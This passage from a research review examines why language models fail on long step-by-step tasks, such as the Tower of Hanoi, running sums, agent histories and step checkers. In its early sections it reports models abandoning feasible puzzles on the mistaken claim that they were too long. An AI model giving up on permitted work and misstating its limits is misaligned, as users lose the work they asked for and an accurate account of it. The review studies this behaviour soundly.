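*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, contains three objections. The first is that long answers run into output limits. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. That limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. In a revised version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short.

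Lawsen also pointed out that the study's river-crossing puzzles have no solution when there are six or more pairs of people and the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, along with towers of more than 12 disks, but replied that the models already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves. A length limit can't explain that failure, and so few moves leave little room for errors to accumulate, so a wrong plan or a misread constraint is more likely.

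Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. The trial was small, but it supports the view that the models had learned the method. It doesn't test whether they could carry it out themselves, because the program generates the moves.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often models give up. It tested six models on towers of up to 12 disks and used a panel of language models to find answers that abandoned the task as too long. Such answers made up 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, two of the main models in the original dispute. The share was 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

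All the puzzles fitted within the models' actual length limits. Models tended to overestimate the tokens they had used by about 24% in answers containing complaints about length, and to underestimate them by about 19% in other answers. Fine-tuning on successful solutions without such complaints cut the complaints by more than half. Misjudging length therefore probably explains much of the collapse in the older models, but little of it in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mostly attempted the puzzles and made mistakes.

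### More moves with the same number of disks

The tests described so far made towers taller and solutions longer at the same time. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) varied only the length, by always using ten disks and asking for the first *c* moves. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorized solution would be useless, and supplied a direct rule that uses the binary form of the move number to determine which disk to move. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as *c* grew, so neither taller towers nor the lack of a plan can be the cause.

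Their explanation resembles Xiao and Liu's for long written sums: attention picks up more noise as the text grows, and the model makes a mistake when the noise passes a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, where noise can push the answer in two independent directions, the chance of a flawless answer is

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* *c*²))

where *r* measures the noise. Suppose accuracy is 90% at 100 moves. The formula then gives 44% at 200 moves, whereas a constant error rate would give 81%. At 50 moves it gives more than 99.9%. Accuracy stays near perfect for a while and then drops quickly.

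Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant, independent error rate didn't fit their data well. Errors accumulate, but each step also seems to become less reliable as the text gets longer. Their curve fitted most of eight tasks, including one where the model repeatedly multiplies and adds small numbers and every result stays between −9 and 9. The good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism, because the curve has two adjustable parameters and a version with slower noise growth fitted about as well. Their multiplication experiment gives more direct support. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when told to label each digit with its place, did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without labels. The tags in Xiao and Liu's written arithmetic have the same purpose.

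### A million moves without a mistake

If long text makes each move less reliable, giving every move a fresh context should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the alternating procedure, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and returned one move and the resulting position. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

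They first ran the single-step test that had been missing from the earlier dispute. They took correct positions from puzzles of various sizes and asked several models for the next move. The error rate differed between models but barely changed as the number of disks grew. In the full run, it was about one in 1,000 for answers of up to roughly 700 tokens. Longer answers were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused. In one long answer, the model considered moving disk 2 while disk 1 was still on top of it.

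One error per 1,000 moves would still ruin a million-move solution, so the system votes. It discards badly formatted or overlong answers and samples until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with one another, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any mistake in the whole solution is roughly 0.1%. The system made no mistakes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer puzzles require little extra computation per move.

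A weaker model handled far taller towers once each move had a short context, which is strong evidence that the eight-disk collapse did not come from unfamiliar positions. The result isn't evidence that models learn to handle taller towers from easy problems, because nobody knows how many Tower of Hanoi solutions were in the training data. People also supplied the procedure and decided what to include in each call's context.

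The error rate varied between positions. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The third peg held 11 disks, with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top, while disk 13 stood alone on the second peg. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the third peg's stack from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. A single disk can't be misread this way, so height may have mattered here, but most other tall stacks caused no trouble. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few positions were so much harder.

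### Positions that defeat voting

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, and Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show in *LEAD* what happens when it isn't. They also gave models one position at a time, along with a direct strategy, and measured the error rate on every move. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, so voting could correct its mistakes.

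Checkers Jumping starts with *n* red pieces on the left, a gap, and *n* blue pieces on the right, and the two colours have to change places. Here, by contrast, the models made almost no errors on most moves, but they got a few moves wrong more than half the time, for o4-mini from *n* = 12 and for GPT-5.2 at *n* = 15. In most of these errors, the model chose the right move but wrote the new position incorrectly, leaving out or adding a piece in a long run of the same colour.

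Of these results, this one most clearly fits a shift caused by the instance. The history is correct, the context is short and the model can identify the right move, but it is unreliable at copying long runs of identical symbols, which don't occur in small puzzles. Accumulated errors can't explain the failures, because with voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle at *n* = 14, failed at *n* = 15, and solved 96% at *n* = 16, which takes more moves. The hard positions also differed from model to model, so the puzzle's rules alone don't determine them.

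In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes a missing one easier to notice. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers as well, but they haven't tested this. They had the model predict eight moves ahead and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. On the hardest move at *n* = 15, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at *n* = 13, where voting on isolated moves failed. A fresh context for every step is therefore not always best, since a few correct earlier moves can help a model get a position right that it would otherwise get wrong.

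### Testing height by itself

Meyerson et al. and Pushkin and Abbé have tested single steps on tall puzzles, but neither group reports how error depends on the height of the stack that the model has to read or change. A 20-disk puzzle contains positions with one tall stack and positions with three shorter ones. Grouping the million recorded moves by stack height would be an easy first check.

A cleaner test in Blocksworld, which none of these studies ran, would vary the height of the stacks while keeping the number of blocks fixed. Twenty blocks can form one stack of 20 or ten stacks of two, and both positions take about the same amount of text to describe. If a model got the next move right less often with the single stack, height itself would be the cause. If it did equally well on both but failed on full solutions, the cause would be the length of the run or the accumulated text. A model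 that got single moves right but chose them in a useless order would have a planning problem.

Testing the reduction argument also requires controlling the training data, for instance by training only on stacks of up to five blocks. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) partly does this. It fine-tuned language models on valid Blocksworld plans and examined what they had learned about legal moves. Training on a wider range of positions, for example from random moves, helped the models recover the rules. A good plan visits few positions, so a training set of only good plans can leave out many that a model needs. Random moves with a handful of blocks are easy to generate and check, but they can't produce a stack taller than the number of blocks.

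*Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a format that would suit such an experiment. Each call's input contains only the current stacks, the goal and a pointer, and its output is one move and the input for the next call. Earlier moves drop out of the text, as they do in recursive programs. The input still lists every block, so taller stacks make it longer. Showing only the top block of each stack and the next block the goal requires would remove that difference too, but a program outside the model would then have to keep track of the blocks underneath.

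## Long runs of simple steps in language models

A model that fails on a long puzzle may have followed a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ruled out bad plans by giving the model both the plan and the data. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn, it got one word, looked up the word's value, added it to a running total and wrote only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the totals are 88 and 57.

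The main test used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. That implies an average error rate of about 4.5% per turn. At a steady 1%, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

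Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, checking whether the new total equaled the model's previous total plus the correct value. A model that had wrongly reached 60 and then added the correct value, 10, to get 70 received full credit for that turn. Although earlier mistakes didn't lower later scores, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, whereas a constant error rate would have kept it flat.

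Models stayed near perfect over long runs when each step only required looking up a value or only required adding a pair of numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each value.

### Separating a long history from a wrong one

Accuracy could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. This extends the single-step test to histories that contain errors. When every earlier answer is correct, past mistakes can't explain a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the cause can't be length, which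 stays the same.

Both drops appeared, but model size affected them differently. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from the ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt, because a model trained to continue text plausibly will treat a history of wrong sums as a sign that the next one should be wrong too.

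This is compatible with Xin's swap experiments, where Qwen3-14B almost always continued correctly from a wrong arrangement, because Xin replaced only a single state. One wrong state is still an ordinary state to continue from, just as a wrong total in the running sum is still an ordinary number. The unfamiliar part of the step input is the earlier text, in which many of the answers don't follow from the words.

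Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found the same effect on a task where the right answer at each step depends only on the question, not on earlier answers. The model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. Amit and colleagues corrupted or corrected letters the model had already written, then had it write the next one again. Corrupting earlier letters made the next one more likely to be wrong. Errors anywhere in the answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters.

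Length also mattered, but 95% of its effect had appeared by about the 67th letter. This estimate is less certain because Amit and colleagues inferred it from a statistical model rather than varying length directly. In that model, allowing for earlier errors reduced the total drop with length only from 0.50 to 0.43, so most of the drop was due to length itself.

### Reasoning before each answer

The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which they reason before answering. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers and may weaken the models' tendency to continue whatever came before. The chat history also leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, which may reduce their influence.

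In their reasoning, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Ignoring all earlier totals would protect a model from wrong ones, but the model would then have to add up every value since the start, a much longer calculation than the single step in the reduction argument. The fix may therefore work partly by replacing that step with a different one.

Telling Gemma 3 to think step by step did not have the same effect. Its accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose, even when a program wrote matching chains of thought for the artificial history. Asking models to check their previous total each turn helped Gemma 3 early on but used up its context sooner, and it barely helped thinking models. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns worked better, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. This is possible because the last total contains everything the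 next step needs, as in Abbe and colleagues' inductive scratchpad.

Reasoning also lets a model process many words in one turn. None of the large models tested could reliably add the values of more than six words at once without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words at an accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (all 2025 models). If GPT-5 had made every addition in sequence, its error rate would have been about one in 10,000 additions. But a model that gets all the words at once can add them in any order or in groups, so this result doesn't prove that GPT-5 completed a 2,176-step chain.

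### The total also grows

Like the running total of random digits, this one grows with the list, which may add a shift caused by the instance. A value drawn evenly from −99 to 99 has a standard deviation of 57.4. Each run also keeps one set of 100 values, whose average is rarely exactly zero, so the total tends to drift. Its typical (root-mean-square) size after *n* turns is

57.4 × √(0.99*n* + *n*²/100)

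or about 240 after 15 turns and 810 after 100. By turn 100, roughly one total in five has four digits.

With a correct history, the drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 could therefore come from longer text, larger totals or both, and Sinha and colleagues report no control for the size of the totals. Size probably explains little of the drop, because accuracy declined only slowly when models received the numbers directly, even though the totals grew in the same way. Larger totals also can't explain self-conditioning if the artificial totals are of similar size, because the correct total at turn 100 is the same whatever share of the earlier answers is wrong.

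Keeping only the remainder after dividing the total by 100 would fix the number of possible combinations of total and value at 100 × 199 = 19,900. Any decline that remained with a correct history would then come from the length of the text.

### Learners that leave their teacher's path

Researchers in imitation learning studied the effect of a learner's own mistakes long before language models wrote out their reasoning. Imitation learning trains a program to copy a teacher's actions, such as steering a car in a racing game. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the gap in performance between the learner and the teacher can grow with the square of the number of steps. The teacher stays on the track, so the training data contain only states on the track, and one bad turn can put the learner on the grass, where it has no examples to copy.

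Suppose the learner errs with probability ε on the states that the teacher visits. At each of *T* steps, it has a chance of about ε of leaving the teacher's path, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

cost of learner ≤ cost of teacher + *T*²ε

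With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, this allows 10 extra mistakes. A learner whose error rate stayed at 0.001 everywhere would make 0.1 mistakes on average.

Quadratic growth in errors doesn't require unfamiliar states. Ross and colleagues cite an example whose formula matches that of a running parity. Each update goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong update flips every later answer until another wrong update flips them back. At the same values of ε and *T*, an average of 4.7 answers are wrong, but only 0.1 updates are. Comparing each running total with the true one would similarly count one wrong update as many errors, and scoring only the updates avoids this.

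The repair that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the teacher's runs. It then acts by itself while the teacher notes what the right action would have been in each state the learner reached. These notes join the training data, the learner trains again on everything, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, one of the learners satisfies

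cost of learner ≤ cost of teacher + *uT*ε + a constant

Here ε is the error that remains on the states the learners visited, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can steer back onto the track within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to *T*. If nobody can undo the mistake, *u* can be as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than before.

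The square law is also less general than it seemed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a learner trained only on the teacher's runs can achieve linear growth too. The result holds when the teacher always acts the same way in a given state, the learner uses one rule at every step and can represent the teacher's rule, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which is the usual loss for language models. Under these conditions, corrections on the learner's own states need not help. Foster and colleagues still expect them to help in practice, where learners rarely meet the conditions exactly.

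Reinforcement learning gives thinking models practice similar to DAgger's, because they train on text they wrote themselves, including their mistakes. However, the training signal is usually a reward for the result rather than a teacher's correction of each step. This practice may partly explain why they resisted wrong histories.

DAgger does not by itself prepare a learner for harder problems, because it collects corrections only on states that the learner reaches in its training problems. If those problems are lists of five words, correct totals stay between -495 and 495. The learner's mistakes may add some unusual totals, but training will not require it to continue from a total of 3,000 or read a history of 200 turns. DAgger's guarantee applies to problems drawn from the same source and with the same number of steps.

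To cover longer lists, someone would have to run the learner on them and correct it there. This is easier for the teacher than priming, because the teacher supplies one next step at a time instead of a finished solution. That is trivial for a sum, but for a research problem it means judging a step deep inside work that nobody may fully understand. Self-training on longer problems needs no teacher because the model trains on its own answers, but it also trains on any mistakes in them.

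### A counter that held where the sum decayed

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B carry an even simpler state through 400 steps. At each step, the model received a record containing a code, two numbers and a random string. It replied with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its replies stayed in the history, and thinking was off.

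The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on each of two machines. This is consistent with the running-sum result, because adding 1 to the number in the previous line is much easier than looking up a value and adding it. It also shows that carried state need not decay in a long text. The result depends on the model, though. Over 400 steps, the counter failed in 14 of 20 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model and in 2 of 20 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

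When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, and more than 60% of all lines had a wrong count. Errors in the sums and codes did not measurably increase. Inserting a list of the codes seen so far reduced errors in spotting duplicates, but the counter again failed in every run, usually much earlier than with the irrelevant text.

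Serval then changed one count in the history to the true value plus 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value but applied the rule correctly, as in Xin's swap task, and the offset was still there 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the last true count came before each record, the model returned to the right count within one or two steps in all 20 runs.

The reminder also protected the counter against irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the table shows how many of 20 runs had at least one counter error:

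| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 |
| Irrelevant block and the true count | 0 |

A single reminder after the first error did not reliably correct the count. Of 15 runs that received one, 4 stayed correct to the end and 5 never returned to the right count. Most of the other 6 recovered for a while and then failed again. The model seems to follow the numbers in its own history unless something repeatedly contradicts them. A program that already knew the answer supplied the reminders, so the tests show only how well the model can use outside corrections.

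Spotting duplicates got harder late in the run. The rate at which the model first missed a duplicate rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Some late duplicates had first appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can't happen near the start. False alarms on new codes also rose as more codes accumulated, from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second. In an exploratory check, when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rate still rose on both machines, although each had only five late errors. This looks like a shift caused by the instance, since the history was correct and the model had more to search.

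### Carrying a state through 196 tool calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests a model on computing an MD5 hash, a task whose state is large but fixed in size, unlike a running sum, which grows, or a counter, which is trivial. MD5 turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint by mixing four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds. The open model gpt-oss-120b had to make 196 tool calls in order. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to pass the right numbers to each call and rearrange the four numbers after each round. Almost every state is new to the model, but late states look no different from early ones.

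With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. If errors were independent, this 62% would imply an accuracy of about 99.75% per call. At 99% per call, only 14% of runs would be correct. Another 71 runs with that provider ended without an answer, but some of these were abandoned development runs, so the true success rate is between 20% and 62%.

Most failures were slips in carrying the state, such as putting the four numbers in the wrong order or skipping a call. This was still true when a second copy of the model replaced the tools and did the arithmetic by voting. In seven long runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, the second half of a 16-round block in which every round uses the same kind of operation. A constant chance of error at each step wouldn't produce the same gap seven times. The model wrote the round number into its tool calls in every round,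 but this did not prevent the skips.

In the MD5 experiments, keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context made the largest difference, and success collapsed without it. The model had to keep its place in the procedure and rearrange four long numbers after every round. Thinking models did well without their earlier reasoning in the running-sum experiments, but there the dictionary and the words remained in view, so a model could always recalculate.

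When Pai and Xian moved the same reasoning, word for word, from its usual place in the transcript to the visible reply, the model still failed, usually within 12 to 24 calls, so lost information doesn't fully explain the failures. They conclude that the reasoning channel acts as the model's working memory. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to use tools with its reasoning in one place, so the new layout was an unfamiliar step input even though it contained the same words.

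### When the mistake is still there

Agents, which act on files, websites and databases through tools, also do worse on longer tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer work, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take under 45 minutes, and no model shown completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes. Longer tasks also tend to be more complicated, so these scores don't show how much of the decline comes from the agents' own mistakes.

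Experiments that edit an agent's history give better evidence. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) compares matched runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and finds that inserting failed actions into the history lowers the success rate by about 6 percentage points. A failed action can leave the simulated house unchanged, so the added text alone can do harm. Small models may even repeat a failed call. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), the chance that a model chose a particular call from four options rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the history showed that call failing.

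Deleting such mistakes from the history would work in the running sum, because the text is the whole state, but an agent's mistake can also persist outside the text. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through planning tasks, after the agents had stored a wrong value. They edited the history but left the stored value alone, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

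| History given to the next model | Next few unfinished items it got right |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had stored the right value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a neutral note | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note giving the error and the right value | 66% |

The rewritten history contained the right value and no visible mistake, yet it did worse than leaving the mistake in view, plausibly because it made unfinished work look finished. The note and the rewrite also differ in other ways, including who appears to be speaking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness.

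In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues told the agent that a change to a database had either succeeded or failed, and separately controlled whether the change was really there. When the change was missing, a message reporting success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When it was present, the same message raised the share from 38% to 49%. A shorter or cleaner history therefore helps an agent only if it still describes the state the next step starts from.

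## Step checkers trained on easier mathematics

A model that judges solutions, instead of writing them, puts the reduction argument to its most direct use in supervision. A process reward model is a language model trained to judge each step of a solution. People could label the steps in problems they understand, train a checker on those labels, and let it grade solutions that they can't mark reliably themselves. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, write such a checker as

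verdict on step *j* = PRM(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ⱼ)

where *q* is the question and *s*₁ to *s*ⱼ are the steps so far. The right verdict is 1 if all of these steps are correct and 0 otherwise. Everything in the brackets is part of the step input, so the checker needs coverage just as a solver does.

The checker's job still looks safer than the solver's. A step is usually a line or two, however long the solution, and it has to follow from what came before in both school algebra and research proofs. The checker doesn't have to find the idea behind the solution. If it outputs only a score for each step, those scores aren't part of its later input, so one wrong score can't distort the next.

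Harder problems can undermine this in several ways. A checker can confirm that 3*x* + 6 = 3(*x* + 2) from that line alone, but judging a step that applies a theorem requires knowledge of the theorem and its conditions. A step on line 12 may depend on a restriction stated on line 2. Solutions to hard problems also skip operations that an easy solution would write out, so the checker has to infer more between steps. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim can make a proof unsound even when the remaining steps are locally valid.

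### Training on levels 1 to 3

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained checkers on step labels for levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5, where the training data included only the questions. In one test, they had a model write many solutions to each problem, then chose the answer by a vote that weighted each solution by the checker's scores. This beat an unweighted vote, and by more on the hard levels than on the easy ones.

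They also used the checker's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Then reinforcement on easy problems, using their answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Then reinforcement on all problems, using all their answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |
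| Then reinforcement on all problems, using the checker and the easy answers | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The gain on hard problems is small. Levels 4 and 5 make up about 262 of the 500 test problems, and the model trained with the checker solved about seven more of them than the imitation model. Reinforcement on easy problems alone had already added five. The checker compares more favourably with the true answers, since the model given the checker's scores on the hard problems solved 39 of them, while the model given the true answers solved about 28.

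Another training method on another dataset gave a worse result. Adding hard problems graded by the checker lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 16.0% to 10.7%. Adding the problems' true answers as well raised it only to 12.2%, so the checker's wrong verdicts were probably not the main cause of the drop.

Sun and colleagues judged their checkers mainly by the final answers the checkers helped produce, not by accuracy on single steps. A checker can misjudge many steps and still improve a vote among solutions, as long as correct solutions tend to score higher than wrong ones.

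Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, come closer to a controlled comparison, because they tested the same level 5 problems with and without level 5 in the training data. One of their checkers estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a search keeps the partial solutions with the highest estimates. With one finished solution per problem, the search beat unguided sampling by 7.0 percentage points when training included level 5 and by 1.2 points when it didn't. With 32 solutions, the search did worse than sampling, by 23.9 points with level 5 in training and 32.8 points without it, largely because the checker discarded every partial solution that could have succeeded.

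Leaving out level 4 instead also hurt performance, even though training still included the harder level 5. With 32 solutions, the deficit on level 4 problems grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from any gap in the training data, even one below the hardest level. Results with a process reward model were mixed. Without level 5, its deficit grew only from 37.8 to 39.1 points, and its advantage with a single solution rose from 2.5 to 5.0 points. The model that wrote the solutions was also trained differently in each case, so the checker may not be responsible for all of these differences.

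### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the verdicts directly. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems from four sources, and the checker must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones, so a checker that approves everything gets zero. The first three models in the table are trained checkers, and the others are general models prompted to critique the solution.

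| Model | GSM8K (school) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH (olympiad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Harder problems have longer solutions, which give a checker more chances to make a mistake. GSM8K solutions average about five steps and Omni-MATH solutions about eight. If each checker had kept the same accuracy per step and were equally good on flawed and flawless solutions, the extra steps would have lowered Skywork's score from 70.8 to about 59, the PRM800K checker's from 68.2 to about 55, and o1-mini's from 93.2 to about 90. All three scores fell further than that, so single steps were also harder to judge.

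Some of Skywork's collapse may simply come from the cut-off used to separate right steps from wrong ones. Skywork gives each step a score, and Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K. If scores run higher or lower on olympiad problems, that cut-off would misclassify steps that Skywork still ranks correctly.

The source of the training labels also matters. The PRM800K checker learned from human judgements of steps in solutions to MATH problems. Math-Shepherd's labels come from a program that continues each partial solution several times and records how often it reaches the right answer. On hard problems, reaching the right answer is a poor guide to whether the steps are valid. A wrong step appeared in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K and in 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH.

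Human annotators also struggled with the hard problems. They had doctoral-level expertise but became so hesitant on competition problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even then, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 66.7% on GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because too few annotators agreed. The remaining labels may still contain more mistakes on the hard problems, which would make checkers look worse there than they are.

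Zhu and colleagues tried to make unfamiliar steps more familiar to their checker by showing it similar questions and steps from a database. This raised its score from 65.6 to 74.6 on GSM8K and from 50.9 to 57.3 on Omni-MATH, so the gap between school and olympiad problems widened slightly.

### Checkers that reason before judging

The general models in ProcessBench could reason before giving a verdict, while the trained checkers gave a score immediately. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a checker to reason first. They had a reasoning model write assessments of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. These covered about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the full set. The checker fine-tuned on them, ThinkPRM, outscored ordinary checkers trained on the full set by up to 8 points on the two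 olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench.

When the checkers chose among solutions to MATH problems, ThinkPRM's advantage appeared mainly at levels 3 to 5. It also did better than the ordinary checker on physics and programming, although both were trained only on mathematics. These results are the best evidence here that a checker trained on a small set of labels can carry over to harder problems. But most of the ability probably came from the underlying reasoning model, which had already learned a great deal of mathematics. The thousand training examples mostly taught it to give verdicts reliably. Before fine-tuning, such models often repeated the same reasoning or started solving the problem themselves.

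Reasoning also brings back a distribution shift that a simple scorer avoids, because the checker's earlier verdicts become part of its input. After ThinkPRM marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to reject later ones. Language models that keep a running total are similarly affected by their own earlier errors.

Later work disagrees about how much human labelling of steps a checker needs. Khalifa and colleagues got a clearly worse checker when they selected assessments only by whether the verdict on the final answer was right, even with almost twice as many examples. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also finds that step labels remain particularly important on ProcessBench, where a checker trained on automatically guessed labels did very poorly. But *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a checker only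 for right verdicts on whole solutions and finds that the checker also gets better at judging steps. Reinforcement learning may succeed where selecting examples failed because the checker can practise many ways of reaching a verdict, though it still needs problems with known answers.

### Proofs by frontier models

ProcessBench is now an easy test for good checkers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder one, built from 80 recent olympiad problems with solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the strongest trained checkers, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the same Hard2Verify task, and 85.8 when it had to judge every step.

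Weak checkers failed by approving nearly everything. One checker accepted a solution in which Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The same checker also missed a case that Claude left out of a proof. Hard solutions are difficult to check because they contain larger leaps like these, where each line can look fine even though part of the argument is missing.

Longer reasoning helped the open model gpt-oss-120B, whose score on single steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 short assessments was barely better than a single one, probably because the model tended to miss the same errors each time.

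The second benchmark has both harder problems and solutions from stronger models, so the drop can't be attributed to difficulty alone. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated these effects by having 15 models judge one another's whole solutions. On harder problems, checkers recognized fewer of the right solutions but were not consistently worse at catching wrong ones. When stronger models wrote the solutions, checkers instead caught fewer of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, whose mistakes were less obvious. This suggests that the checkers in Hard2Verify missed so many errors partly because strong models had made them.

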